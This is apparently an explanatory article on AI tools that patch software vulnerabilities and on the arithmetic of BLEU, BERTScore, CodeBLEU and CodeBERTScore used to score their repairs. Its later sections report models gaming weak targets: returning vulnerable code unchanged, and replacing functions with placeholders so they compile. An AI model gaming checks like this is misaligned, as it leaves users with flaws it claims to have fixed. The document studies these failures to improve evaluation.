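Google also uses CodeMender in OSS-Fuzz, its free service for finding bugs in open-source software by running programs on huge numbers of unusual inputs. Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, say that OSS-Fuzz now attaches patches to some of its reports of memory errors in C and C++ projects. These reports suit an agent because each includes an input that causes a crash, which can be used to test the patch directly. Google checks that each patch compiles, stops the crash and passes the project's functional tests.

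Google splits the work of patching its own cloud software among four agents. Betz and Shah (2026) explain in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that one reproduces a crash, another traces how it happens, a third writes the patch, and the last compiles and tests it. A human then reviews the patches that pass.

OpenAI's agent, first called Aardvark and later Codex Security, also tries to trigger each suspected flaw in an isolated environment. It then explains the flaw step by step and attaches a patch that a person can review and apply with one click, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*. OpenAI released Codex Security as a research preview in March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Releases AI Agent Security Tool for Research Preview*, 2026).

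SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic announces Claude Security public beta to find and fix software vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic's tool began in February 2026 as Claude Code Security and entered public beta in April as Claude Security. Anthropic's first announcement, *Claude Code Security*, said that the model rechecks its findings and gives each one severity and confidence ratings. According to Anthropic's *Claude Security*, the current version also recommends a patch for every finding and marks the flaw as fixed once the repair ships. GitHub has offered a similar feature, Copilot Autofix, since 2024.

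All of these tools give the developer an explanation along with the code, which makes the distinction between advice and patches less clear. The explanation can make a patch easier to review, though it may also make a wrong patch more convincing.

Newer models may need less supervision. Google says that Gemini 4 Argon can find, confirm and patch critical flaws without human help (Zorz, 2026, *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*). It scored 68% on a set of vulnerability repair tasks, tying for first place. But a model's ability to write a patch unaided doesn't justify installing the patch without review, and Google still uses audits and human checks as its agents rewrite some of the company's code.

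### What developers and maintainers report

Much of the newer evidence about how developers work with these tools comes from field projects, which lack a comparison group like the one in the VulAdvisor trial. In June 2026, OpenAI announced an effort with the security firm Trail of Bits to repair important open-source software (*Patch the Planet*, 2026). Each participating project gets a Trail of Bits engineer for a week. The engineers use OpenAI's models to find flaws, review the results and write patches.

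According to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), dozens of engineers found hundreds of bugs in the first week and submitted 64 code changes and 51 bug reports to 19 projects. These figures don't show how many of the changes maintainers accepted. They also don't show how much the models contributed, since expert engineers working full time would have found and repaired some flaws anyway.

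Kilian and Ingram acknowledge that many AI-written patches take projects more work to sort and review than they are worth. OSS-Fuzz therefore sends no patches to projects that restrict AI code, and maintainers can opt out. Google engineers also personally review each proposed patch, as a temporary measure during the beta phase. If Google drops that step, maintainers will have to catch whatever the automated checks miss.

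Those mistakes can be hard to spot. The password manager company 1Password tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six complex, high-impact vulnerabilities. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet report in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* that few patches fully removed the flaw without changing how the program behaved. Some closed only one of several routes to the flaw, and others added a fragile check that passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. The researchers chose difficult cases, so the models would probably do better on a simple overflow like the file server's. For difficult cases, they recommend supervision by engineers who know the codebase well, but overloaded maintainers lack that help.

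## How BLEU and BERTScore are calculated

A developer can test a patch by running the repaired program, but can't test written advice this way. Testing patches also takes a lot of work. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2023) point out in *CodeBERTScore* that someone has to write tests for each example by hand and run the model's code in isolation in case it does damage.

Many studies measure how closely a model's output resembles a reference, which is the known patch or suggestion. Zhang and colleagues scored VulAdvisor's suggestions with BLEU and BERTScore, and Sultana and colleagues scored patches with BLEU and four related measures. A program can calculate thousands of these scores in a minute without anyone having to decide whether a repair works. The scores can mislead, because dangerous advice can closely resemble the reference and sound advice can be completely different from it.

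### BLEU counts shared word sequences

Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU in 2002 to score machine translations. It measures how many of the n-grams (sequences of n words) in the candidate, the text being scored, also occur in the reference. The usual version, BLEU-4, uses sequences of one to four words.

Suppose the reference for the file server is "add a check that the length is less than the buffer size". One model writes the same sentence with "greater" in place of "less". A developer who followed this advice would block safe messages and let through those that overflow the buffer. Another model writes "reject input unless it is shorter than the buffer", which is a sound repair. The table shows what share of each suggestion's sequences also occur in the reference.

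| Sequence length | Harmful suggestion ("greater") | Sound suggestion ("reject input…") |
|---|---|---|
| One word | 11 of 12 | 4 of 9 |
| Two words | 9 of 11 | 2 of 8 |
| Three words | 7 of 10 | 1 of 7 |
| Four words | 5 of 9 | 0 of 6 |

These shares are called precisions. The wrong word in the harmful suggestion causes mismatches in one single word, two word pairs, three three-word sequences and four four-word sequences. All the other words and sequences match.

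BLEU clips the match counts, so a sequence of words can't match more often than it occurs in the reference. If the reference contains "the" twice, for example, the output "the the the the" gets a single-word precision of 2 out of 4 instead of 4 out of 4.

The program then combines the four precisions:

BLEU = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the precision for single words, p₂ for pairs, and so on. Multiplying the four and taking the fourth root gives their geometric mean, which falls sharply if any of them is low. For the harmful suggestion, the product is 11/12 × 9/11 × 7/10 × 5/9 = 0.292, and its fourth root is 0.735.

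The brevity penalty stops a model from scoring well by writing only the few words it is sure of. If c is the length of the candidate and r the length of the reference, then:

Brevity penalty = 1 if c is greater than r, and otherwise e^(1 − r/c)

Every sequence in "add a check that the length" occurs in the reference, so all four precisions are 1. But the fragment has 6 words and the reference has 12, so the penalty is e^(1 − 12/6) = 0.37, which is also the score. The formula does not separately penalize long candidates, because extra words already lower the precisions. The harmful suggestion is as long as the reference, so its penalty is 1 and its score stays at 0.735. Many papers multiply BLEU by 100 and would report this as 73.5.

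### When no four-word sequence matches

The correct suggestion has a BLEU score of 0. It shares "than the buffer" with the reference but no four-word sequence, so one of the precisions that BLEU multiplies together is zero.

Smoothing replaces the zero with a small number. *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU* (Chen and Cherry, 2014) compares several ways to do this. SacreBLEU, a free program for calculating BLEU, offers three and uses the exponential one by default. Hugging Face's documentation describes another option for single sentences, which leaves out any sequence length with a precision of zero. The next table applies each rule to the sound suggestion, including its brevity penalty of 0.72.

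| Rule | BLEU of the sound suggestion |
|---|---|
| No smoothing | 0 |
| Floor: count a tenth of a match | 0.09 |
| Exponential: count half a match for the first length with none, a quarter for the next, and so on | 0.14 |
| Leave out the four-word sequences | 0.18 |
| Add-one: for two words and up, add 1 to both the matches and the total | 0.19 |

Two studies could therefore report 0.09 and 0.19 for the same sentence and both be correct. Under all of these rules, the sound suggestion scores far below the harmful one, which scores 0.735 under most of them and 0.76 under add-one.

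Smoothing matters much less for a whole test set, because BLEU normally pools the counts from all the texts before dividing. Pooling our two suggestions gives 15 matches out of 21 single words, 11 of 19 pairs, 8 of 17 triples and 5 of 15 sequences of four. With a brevity penalty of 0.87, the pooled score is 0.44. Averaging their separate scores, 0.735 and 0, would give 0.37. If a paper reports only "average BLEU", readers can't tell which calculation it used.

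BLEU can also use several references for one text, counting a sequence as a match if it occurs in any of them. If a second reference read "reject any message unless it is shorter than the buffer", the sound suggestion would score well. But somebody has to write the extra references, and a repair dataset built from real patches usually has only the fix the developers chose.

### How BERTScore compares words by meaning

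*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) addresses the paraphrase problem. In one of its examples, the reference is "people like foreign cars", and BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars" because the first shares more wording with the reference.

BERTScore uses a language model such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, to compare words that aren't identical. The calculation has five steps:

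1. The model reads each text and produces a vector, a long list of numbers, for every token. The vector depends on the surrounding words, so "check" gets different vectors in "check the length" and "cash a check".
2. A program calculates the cosine similarity between every token in the candidate and every token in the reference. This is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.
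3. For each token in the candidate, the program takes the highest similarity to any token in the reference. The average of these is the precision.
4. For each token in the reference, it takes the highest similarity to any token in the candidate. The average of these is the recall.
5. It combines the two into F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

In this example, the candidate is "validate length" and the reference is "check buffer length". The similarities below are invented to show the arithmetic.

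| | check | buffer | length |
|---|---|---|---|
| **validate** | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| **length** | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The best match for "validate" is "check", at 0.8, and the best match for "length" is "length", at 1.0. Precision is (0.8 + 1.0) ÷ 2 = 0.90. For recall, the best matches for "check", "buffer" and "length" score 0.8, 0.5 and 1.0, which gives 2.3 ÷ 3 = 0.77. F1 is 0.83. Recall is lower than precision because the candidate has no close match for "buffer". BLEU would find one matching word and no matching two-word sequences.

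The 1.0 is a simplification, since even the same word rarely gets exactly the same vector in two different sentences.

Matching is greedy, meaning that each token gets its best match even if another token already has it. In the example, the candidate's "length" is the best match for both "buffer" and "length". Zhang, Kishore and colleagues also tried finding the best overall matching between the two sentences, but this gave no consistent improvement.

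### Optional word weights

BERTScore can give rare words more weight, much as VulAdvisor does with rare names in code. The weight of a word is its inverse document frequency (idf):

Weight = −log(share of the references that contain the word)

Suppose "check" occurs in half of the references in a test set, "length" in a tenth and "buffer" in a twentieth. With natural logarithms, their weights are 0.69, 2.30 and 3.00. The weighted recall of the example is (0.69 × 0.8 + 3.00 × 0.5 + 2.30 × 1.0) ÷ (0.69 + 3.00 + 2.30) = 0.73, down from 0.77, because the missing word, "buffer", is the rarest of the three.

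Idf weighting may not help when scoring repair suggestions. Verbs such as "add", "check" and "remove" are common in them, so idf would give little weight to the words that tell a developer what to do. VulAdvisor's training instead gave those words extra weight. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues found that idf clearly helped when they scored image captions but made little consistent difference for translations.

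The weights also come from the test set's references, so they are the same for all systems tested on that set but change from one set to another. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2023) warn in the documentation for their software, *bert-score 0.3.13*, that the weights become unreliable when there are few references.

### Why raw scores bunch near the top

A cosine can range from −1 to 1, but raw BERTScores fall in a small part of that interval. With RoBERTa-large, the software's default model for English, they often lie between 0.85 and 0.95, according to the BERTScore developers' note on rescaling.

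Zhang, Kishore and colleagues suggest the cause may be the geometry such models learn. If most vectors point in roughly the same direction, any two words get a fairly high similarity score. The matching must push scores up further, because it always takes the highest similarity, and a longer sentence has more words to choose from.

To make the numbers easier to read, the developers rescale them. They pair up random sentences, at least half a million pairs for each language, and calculate the average score of these unrelated pairs. This is the baseline, b:

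Rescaled score = (raw score − b) ÷ (1 − b)

After rescaling, a text no closer to the reference than a random sentence scores about 0, and an identical text still scores 1. In the software's example, the same texts have an F1 of 0.959 before rescaling and 0.759 after, which implies a baseline of about 0.83. So if RoBERTa-large had produced the F1 of 0.83 in our toy example, the two phrases would have been about as similar as two random sentences.

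Rescaling keeps the systems in the same order but widens the gaps between their scores. With this baseline, a difference of 0.01 becomes about 0.06. A reader who mistakes a raw 0.90 for a rescaled score would think a mediocre match was excellent.

BERTScore's standard baseline is probably too low for repair suggestions, because it comes from random sentences on many subjects. Two suggestions for unrelated flaws may both begin "Add a check to ensure that" and then mention a buffer or a pointer, so they would score well above 0 even after rescaling. A researcher could measure this effect by shuffling the references and comparing each suggestion with the fix for a different flaw. The software accepts custom baselines, so the average score from these mismatched pairs could replace the standard one.

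### Why a reversed meaning can score well

Language models learn what words mean largely from the words around them. "Less" and "greater" appear in much the same contexts, as do "before" and "after", so the vectors within each pair tend to be similar even though swapping the two words can reverse an instruction.

Averaging over all the words then hides most of any remaining difference. The harmful suggestion shows this, again with invented numbers. If the 11 unchanged words each match at 0.99 and "greater" matches "less" at 0.9, precision and recall are both 0.98. If the two opposites matched at only 0.5, both would still be 0.95.

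Leaving out "not" has a similar effect. Precision barely falls because every remaining word still has a close match in the reference, and recall falls by only part of one word's contribution.

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues found similar mistakes when they ranked 560 German-to-English translations by their similarity to a reference. One translation said that a lack of English, rather than German, kept people out of the job market. Human raters ranked it 558th, but BERTScore ranked it 131st. Another said that a border closed on Tuesday night, when it had closed on Monday. Human raters ranked that one 413th, and BERTScore ranked it 135th.

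BERTScore made the opposite mistake with a man's height, which the reference gave as 5ft 11in and the translation as 1.80 metres. Human raters ranked this pair 124th, and BERTScore ranked it 551st. Repair advice often includes such details. A limit of 1 KB is the same as one of 1,024 bytes, but a limit of 1,025 bytes might leave the overflow in place.

The paper's clearest example with a negation is less convincing. BERTScore ranked a sentence with a misplaced "not" 34th, while human raters ranked it 290th. But the misplaced word made the sentence ungrammatical without really changing its meaning, so the raters may have objected to the grammar.

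BERTScore is sensitive to word order because its vectors depend on context. The researchers also tested it on pairs of sentences with swapped words, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". The task was to score true paraphrases higher than false ones, and guessing would score 0.5. BLEU scored 0.527 and BERTScore 0.685. BERTScore still ranked many false paraphrases above true ones, which matters for repair suggestions because the scores need to distinguish between copying data "from the buffer to the file" and copying it "from the file to the buffer".

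### ROUGE-L and exact match

ROUGE-L comes from research on summaries. It finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and compares its length with the length of each text. The sound suggestion shares four words with the reference, "is … than the buffer". These are 4 of the reference's 12 words and 4 of the suggestion's 9, which gives an F1 of 0.38. The harmful suggestion shares 11 of the reference's 12 words and gets 0.92.

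ROUGE-L has an advantage over BLEU for code because it can still match the text on both sides of an extra line in the middle of a patch. BLEU loses every word sequence that the line interrupts. A related measure, chrF, compares short sequences of characters instead of words, so it gives partial credit when one patch uses buf_size and the other uses buffer_size.

Exact match, the measure behind VulRepair's 44%, is the share of outputs identical to the reference. *CodeBLEU* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2020) calls it "perfect accuracy" and considers it too strict. But it avoids BLEU's worst error, because a patch with a reversed comparison gets no credit. If the reference is correct, every match is correct too, so the result is a lower bound on the share of patches that work.

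Exact match can be more informative than BLEU when the texts are whole functions. Suppose a repair changes one token in the middle of a 100-token function. A model that returns the flawed function unchanged still gets a BLEU score of 0.97, because it matches 99 of 100 single tokens, 97 of 99 pairs, 95 of 98 triples and 93 of 97 sequences of four. This probably explains how a bug-fixing system tested by Ren and colleagues had a BLEU score of 90 out of 100 but an exact match rate of only 3%.

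### CodeBLEU

Ren and colleagues designed CodeBLEU to take account of how programs are built. It is a weighted sum of four scores:

CodeBLEU = α × BLEU + β × keyword match + γ × syntax match + δ × data-flow match

- The keyword match is a single-word version of BLEU in which the programming language's reserved words, such as "if" and "return", count five times as much as other words.
- For the syntax match, a program parses both pieces of code into trees that show their grammatical structure. The score is the share of the reference's subtrees that also occur in the candidate. The names at the ends of the branches don't count.
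- For the data-flow match, the program records which variable each value comes from, after replacing the variables' names with numbers. The score is the share of these links in the reference that the candidate also has.

The paper works through an example in which the candidate and the reference differ only in the name of a variable. Any programmer would call the candidate correct. BLEU is 75.71 and the keyword match is 76.46, but the other two scores are both 100. With equal weights of 0.25, CodeBLEU is 88.04. The authors recommend weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 for general use, which would raise it to 95.2. (The caption to the same example gives a BLEU score of 68.14 and a CodeBLEU score of 83.97, perhaps left over from an earlier calculation.)

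In another example, a function should return the average of a list but returns a different variable. BLEU is 95.47, and the syntax match is 100 because the code has the same structure as the correct version. Only the data flow shows that the returned value comes from the wrong variable.

Data flow doesn't catch every reversal. If a patch for the file server checks that the length is greater than the buffer size, its syntax tree has the same shape as the correct patch's, and each value comes from the same variable. By the paper's definitions, the syntax and data-flow matches should both be 100. With the recommended weights, the harmful patch would then score at least 80, plus most of the remaining 20 points for the words it shares with the reference.

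### CodeBERTScore

CodeBERTScore applies BERTScore's method to programs. Zhou and colleagues made three main changes.

They replaced the general language model with CodeBERT, a model of program code, and trained a separate version for each of five languages: Java, Python, C, C++ and JavaScript. They also let the model read the instruction or comment that the code is supposed to follow. The instruction affects the vectors of the code's tokens, but its own words don't count towards the score. Finally, they added a second way to combine precision and recall:

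F3 = 10 × precision × recall ÷ (9 × precision + recall)

F3 gives recall much more weight than F1 does, so it penalises code more heavily for leaving out something the reference contains. The precision of 0.90 and recall of 0.77 from the toy example give an F1 of 0.83 and an F3 of 0.78.

In one example, the CodeBERTScore paper compares two candidates with a reference Java function that finds the position of an item in a list. The first candidate does the same job with a differently written loop. The second keeps nearly all of the reference's code but returns only whether the item is in the list. BLEU scores the incorrect second candidate higher, while CodeBERTScore scores the first higher.

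The method leaves punctuation out of the score, except for arithmetic operators. That makes sense for brackets and semicolons, which appear throughout code. But the less-than and greater-than signs are comparison operators, so if the software applies the rule literally, it leaves them out too. A reversed sign would then affect the score only by changing the vectors of nearby words.

### Settings that papers need to state

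Post (2018) argues in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* that BLEU is a family of measures rather than a single one, and that papers often don't say which one they used. Post examined seven well-known translation papers and couldn't fully determine the BLEU settings used in four of them.

Tokenisation, the way a program splits text into units, causes much of the variation in BLEU scores. Post scored the same translations with several common tokenisation methods, and for German to English the results ranged from 31.2 to 33.0. Many papers claim progress based on smaller differences. Ignoring capital letters raised the highest score from 33.0 to 34.2.

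Code can be split into tokens in even more ways. A program may treat buf_size as one token or split it into "buf", "_" and "size". If the reference is "check len against buf_size" and the candidate says buf_limit instead, the first method finds 3 matches in 4 tokens and the second finds 5 in 6. Lightning AI's *Sacre BLEU Score* notes that SacreBLEU and NLTK, another common program, split text differently, so it also matters which program calculated the score.

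Some choices inflate the scores of every system. When Post replaced rare words with a placeholder in both the translations and the references, one English-to-Finnish score rose from 22.2 to 25.4. Replacing unusual variable names in both the generated and the reference patches would probably raise scores similarly in a repair study. Using more references can also raise scores. The same Finnish translations scored 22.04 with one reference and 25.25 with two.

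For other researchers to compare their own results with a paper's, it needs to state:

- **The texts:** the exact test set, and whether the scores cover whole functions, only the changed lines or suggestions in words.
- **The answers:** how many references each flaw has, how many attempts the model gets, and how the paper chooses among them.
- **BLEU:** the software and version, the tokenisation, the treatment of capital letters, the longest sequence, the smoothing, and whether the score pools the counts or averages separate scores.
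- **BERTScore:** the language model and layer, the software version, any idf weights, whether the score is raw or rescaled, and whether it is precision, recall or F1.
- **CodeBLEU:** the four weights and the programming language.
- **CodeBERTScore:** the model and layer, whether the model read the instruction, and whether the score is F1 or F3.

A language model processes text in stages, called layers, and each produces its own set of vectors. RoBERTa-large has 24 layers, and BERTScore uses the 17th because vectors from the middle layers agreed best with human ratings of translations. That choice was based on translations, not repair advice. For CodeBERTScore, Zhou and colleagues used different layers for different programming languages, from the 7th for Java to the 11th for JavaScript.

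With RoBERTa and similar models, the BERTScore software also ignores everything after the first 510 tokens of a text. Few suggestions are that long, but many functions are. If the flaw is near the end of a long function, the score may cover only code that didn't need repair.

Researchers can avoid most of these omissions by copying one line from the software's output. SacreBLEU prints a signature such as `nrefs:1|case:mixed|eff:no|tok:13a|smooth:exp|version:2.0.0`, which records one reference, unchanged capitals, no omitted sequence lengths, a standard tokeniser called 13a, exponential smoothing and the version number. The BERTScore software prints a similar line listing the model, layer, weights and rescaling.

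A small difference between scores may not be meaningful even when their signatures match. SacreBLEU can also estimate how much a score would vary with a different sample of test sentences. Its documentation compares two translation systems with scores of 26.6 and 26.7, each with a margin of error of 0.6 or 0.7 points. Neither of the program's two significance tests found a significant difference between them. A repair study with only 100 suggestions would usually have a wider margin of error.

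## What BLEU and BERTScore reveal about repairs

Zhang and colleagues compared VulAdvisor with six other systems on about 1,850 functions kept out of the training data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 received only the flawed function and a request for brief advice, while the other systems were trained on the same suggestions as VulAdvisor. For four of the systems, the six doctoral students also rated how closely 100 suggestions resembled the references.

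| System | BLEU | BERTScore | Students' rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulAdvisor | 21.0 | 67.7 | 4.50 |
| CodeBERT | 16.7 | 64.2 | 3.39 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 12.4 | 63.6 | not rated |
| Seq2Seq, an older type of network | 10.9 | 61.8 | 3.19 |
| Transformer, without pre-training | 6.1 | 58.7 | not rated |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.3 | 56.7 | 2.16 |
| GPT-4 | 3.2 | 55.9 | not rated |

The paper calls the lowest-rated system ChatGPT, which probably means GPT-3.5.

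The students ranked the four systems in the same order as BLEU. There are 24 possible orders, so an unrelated score would match theirs only about 4% of the time. The agreement supports using BLEU to rank systems of this kind. BERTScore ranked all seven systems in the same order as BLEU, so it added nothing to the ranking.

The size of a BLEU gap is a poorer guide to how much the students' ratings differed. CodeBERT scored 5.8 BLEU points higher than Seq2Seq, but the students' ratings of the two differed by only 0.20. VulAdvisor scored 4.3 points higher than CodeBERT, and the ratings of those two differed by 1.11.

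### What the agreement leaves out

The students could see the real patch, but they rated the advice on its similarity to the reference, not on whether it would work. A sound repair that differed from the developers' own would have received both a low rating and a low BLEU score. The match between the two rankings therefore shows that BLEU tracks the similarity people see, but it is much weaker evidence that BLEU tracks correctness.

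The references also favour the fine-tuned systems, because those systems learned the references' style from about 14,800 examples, while GPT-4 saw none. GPT-3.5 wrote the references, and 99.4% of its original summaries began with the same phrase.

One flaw shows that a suggested repair can sound like a reference without making sense. The real patch checks that a browser frame exists before using it. Seq2Seq's suggestion began with "Add a check for the pf_exiting function call", which sounds like a reference, but the code contains no such function and the rest of the sentence is meaningless. ChatGPT's suggestion to validate the input was readable but also wrong. Over the whole test set, Seq2Seq's BLEU score was more than three times GPT-4's.

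Length probably lowered GPT-4's score too. The references averaged 55 tokens, while the prompt allowed GPT-4 100 words. If it wrote 100 tokens, even an answer that contained the entire reference would score only about 54. Length alone can't explain a score of 3.2, so most of the gap must come from wording or content. Giving GPT-4 a few references as examples and a tighter length limit would help separate the effects of wording and content.

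The BERTScore values are hard to interpret on their own because the paper doesn't name the exact model or mention rescaling. They are too low to be typical raw scores from the software's default English model. If Zhang and colleagues rescaled them, GPT-4's 55.9 means its advice was much closer to the reference than a random sentence would be. If they are raw scores from another model, 55.9 could mean very little.

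### When CodeBERTScore rises and BLEU falls

Sultana and colleagues used five similarity measures to score patches from their ten small models. Fine-tuning raised CodeBERTScore, CodeBLEU, ROUGE-L and chrF for every model. BLEU-4 rose for six models and fell for the other four. The table shows scores before and after fine-tuning for those four and for DeepSeek R1, the best model overall.

| Model | CodeBERTScore | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L |
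|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.72 → 0.85 | 0.18 → 0.15 | 0.26 → 0.53 |
| CodeLlama | 0.69 → 0.85 | 0.19 → 0.16 | 0.24 → 0.50 |
| Mistral | 0.64 → 0.87 | 0.19 → 0.14 | 0.16 → 0.57 |
| Codestral | 0.66 → 0.85 | 0.18 → 0.13 | 0.26 → 0.55 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.75 → 0.89 | 0.16 → 0.33 | 0.47 → 0.60 |

The paper doesn't explain the split, but shorter output could cause it. Prompted models often wrote long explanations, while fine-tuned models probably wrote little besides the fix. If a fine-tuned model's output matched part of the reference exactly but was only 60% as long, BLEU's brevity penalty would cut its score to 0.51, while its ROUGE-L score would be 0.75. CodeBERTScore has no separate length penalty, so the missing code would lower only its recall.

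Small differences inside the fix would have a similar effect. If a model gets most tokens right but changes a variable name every few tokens, most of the four-token sequences that BLEU counts won't match. ROUGE-L allows gaps between matching tokens, and CodeBERTScore gives partial credit for the different name. The large gains in ROUGE-L fit both explanations.

Some of the gain in CodeBERTScore may not come from better repairs. A model that stops surrounding its code with English sentences will produce text that looks more like the C reference, even if the patch is no better. The researchers also prompted versions of the models trained to follow instructions but fine-tuned the base versions, so the comparison mixes the effect of fine-tuning with the difference between the two versions.

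The drop in BLEU may not mean much either. It is between 0.03 and 0.05, reported without a margin of error or a smoothing rule. Mistral's BLEU-4 without fine-tuning is higher than its ROUGE-L, which is unusual because BLEU-4 depends on longer exact matches. Smoothing or a different way of splitting the text may have raised it.

The best setup also depends on the measure. Llama 3.1 had the highest CodeBLEU in the study, 0.37, when its prompt included worked examples, but its CodeBERTScore was lower with those examples (0.65) than without them (0.72). The fine-tuned DeepSeek R1 scored highest on the other four measures.

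Early in the paper, Sultana and colleagues write that low scores indicate ineffective or insecure fixes. But by the end they say that similarity doesn't show whether a fix works, and they recommend running the patches and having experts check some of them. The later view is better supported, since they didn't run any of the patches.

### Tests against human judgement and working code

Researchers doubted these measures before most of the models in this field existed. *Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2022) examined automatic scores for generated code. According to *Metrics Failure in LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Repair*, it found that BLEU-style measures, including CodeBLEU, agreed only weakly with people's assessments and could rank systems differently from how people did. In the VulAdvisor study, BLEU and the students ranked systems in the same order, but the students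 were rating resemblance, which is what BLEU measures.

*Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics* (2025) later tested metrics without relying on human opinion. It used 1,000 pairs of programs that do the same job, one slow and one fast. A measure of what code does should give every pair the same top score, but CodeBLEU and CodeBERTScore tended to score pairs higher when the two programs looked more alike. The rank correlation between score and visual similarity was about 0.88 for both metrics, where 1 would mean that the scores ranked the pairs exactly by how alike they looked.

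That result is strong evidence that both measures respond to appearance, because the pairs' function did not vary. It doesn't show how often they would score a broken program above a working one. A rank correlation also doesn't measure how far apart the scores were.

*Metrics Failure* tested three small code models directly on vulnerability repair, using 203 functions from Big-Vul. The best model had an average CodeBLEU of 0.675. The original vulnerable functions, submitted unchanged as repairs, scored higher, at 0.775.

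They also scored only the edit. Their measure computes a token F1 between the lines the model added and those the developer added, does the same for removed lines, and averages the two. An unchanged copy scores 0. The three models scored between 0.21 and 0.28, and their ranking was the reverse of their CodeBLEU ranking, mainly because the two with the highest CodeBLEU scores returned the input unchanged about a quarter of the time.

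Even this score is easy to game. A patch that deleted the function's whole body and returned zero averaged 0.22, about the same as the models' patches. It probably earned credit because deleting everything also deletes the lines that the developer removed. The researchers recommend the measure only as a quick screen before deeper checks, and they haven't compared it with human ratings.

BLEU seems to agree with exact match more often when it covers only the changed code. Wang and colleagues scored short edits with a few tokens of context rather than whole functions. Among 11 distinct models, BLEU and exact match ranked only 4 of the 55 pairs differently. In VulAdvisor's patch-writing test, which also scored code changes, the two measures ranked all six combinations of patch writer and advice in the same order.

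This agreement between BLEU and BERTScore somewhat supports using BLEU, but both scores compare a model's repair with the developers' own. A model that often found good but different repairs could still rank too low on both.

### Similarity as a training reward

A weak measure can do more damage when a model is trained to score well on it. In reinforcement learning, a model writes an answer, a program gives it a score called the reward, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

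In *Code Security Vulnerability Repair Using Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, Islam, Bahrami Karkevandi and Najafirad (2024) used this method to train a repair model called SecureCode. They wanted to fix a problem with ordinary fine-tuning. A security patch often adds only one or two lines, so a model can match nearly all of the reference by copying the vulnerable function without them.

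BERTScore is only half of SecureCode's reward:

Reward = CodeBLEU + BERTScore

CodeBLEU compares the repaired lines with the reference repair. The paper describes BERTScore as comparing the model's output with the vulnerable input, but its formula uses the reference instead. If the training followed the description, returning the vulnerable function unchanged would receive the full score for the BERTScore half of the reward. The CodeBLEU half should discourage this because it compares the lines that were supposed to change.

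The paper calls its BERTScore formula F1, but the formula averages only over the reference's tokens, which makes it recall. A model could therefore add unnecessary code without losing any of the BERTScore reward.

Reinforcement learning raised the BLEU score of the largest SecureCode model from 0.80 to 0.86 and its ROUGE-L from 0.81 to 0.88. The smallest model's BLEU score rose more, from 0.50 to 0.70. These gains are weak evidence of better repairs. BLEU is one of the four parts of CodeBLEU, so training on CodeBLEU should raise BLEU whether or not the patches work. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that BLEU and ROUGE-L don't capture the security of a repair.

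The paper offers three example repairs as further evidence, but one looks doubtful. In a function from Google's TensorFlow library, the model added a line to release a lock. TensorFlow's lock object releases itself when its block of code ends, so the new line probably repairs nothing and may not compile.

Some of the same researchers also built SecRepair, but there are conflicting accounts of its reward. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) describes it as CodeBLEU plus BERTScore. *A Survey of LLM-based Automated Program Repair* (2025) lists unit tests, similarity checks and a bonus for removing unsafe patterns. The original paper, *LLM-Powered Code Vulnerability Repair with Reinforcement Learning and Semantic Reward* (Islam, Khoury and colleagues, 2024), links the semantic reward in its abstract to writing code comments that describe the flaw. For SecureCode's reward, the literature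 review *Large Language Model for Vulnerability Detection and Repair* (2024) gives the same two parts as the SecureCode paper.

Training a model to match the developers' repairs would probably encourage copying and cautious, familiar wording. If swapping "less than" and "greater than" barely changes the reward, training would do little to correct that mistake. It would also discourage better repairs that the developers didn't think of.

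*Metrics Failure* shows how quickly a model can exploit another weak target, compilation. For three rounds, the researchers gave a small DeepSeek model its compiler errors and let it try again. The share of patches that compiled rose from 3.9% to 9.4%. Some of the newly compiling patches had replaced the whole function with a bare declaration or a placeholder. The prompting did not change the model's weights, but training could make this behaviour routine.

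Similarity to a known patch can still be a useful training reward. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained a model with 14 billion weights to repair code, rewarding it either for word overlap with the known patch or for similarity in meaning, as rated by a larger model. Training generally improved repair, and the larger model's ratings worked better than word overlap. They remained useful even when the model's patch looked little like the known one. The experiment covered general software repair, so results may differ for security flaws.

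*Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* (2025) uses a more structured reward. It trains its system, SeCuRepair, with BLEU alone at first, then adds comparisons of syntax, data flow and control flow (the order in which a program's steps can run). Its main test measure, CodeBLEU, includes all of these except control flow, so the training target and the test overlap here too. People also rated the patches, but again for similarity to the reference. The paper counts a rating of 3 out of 5 as a "workable draft".

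Some newer rewards rely less on a reference. *SynthFix* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines compiler checks, security scans and, where available, tests that run the code. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* recommends running patches whenever possible and using similarity for vulnerability repair when they can't be run.

### Where similarity scores are still useful

The main alternative to these scores for written advice is to have people rate it, which is slow. Zhang and colleagues needed 1,200 ratings to cover 100 functions, because three students rated each of the four systems' suggestions. Rating all seven systems on the full test set this way would have taken about 39,000 ratings. BLEU needs no raters, and another team can repeat the calculation later and get the same numbers.

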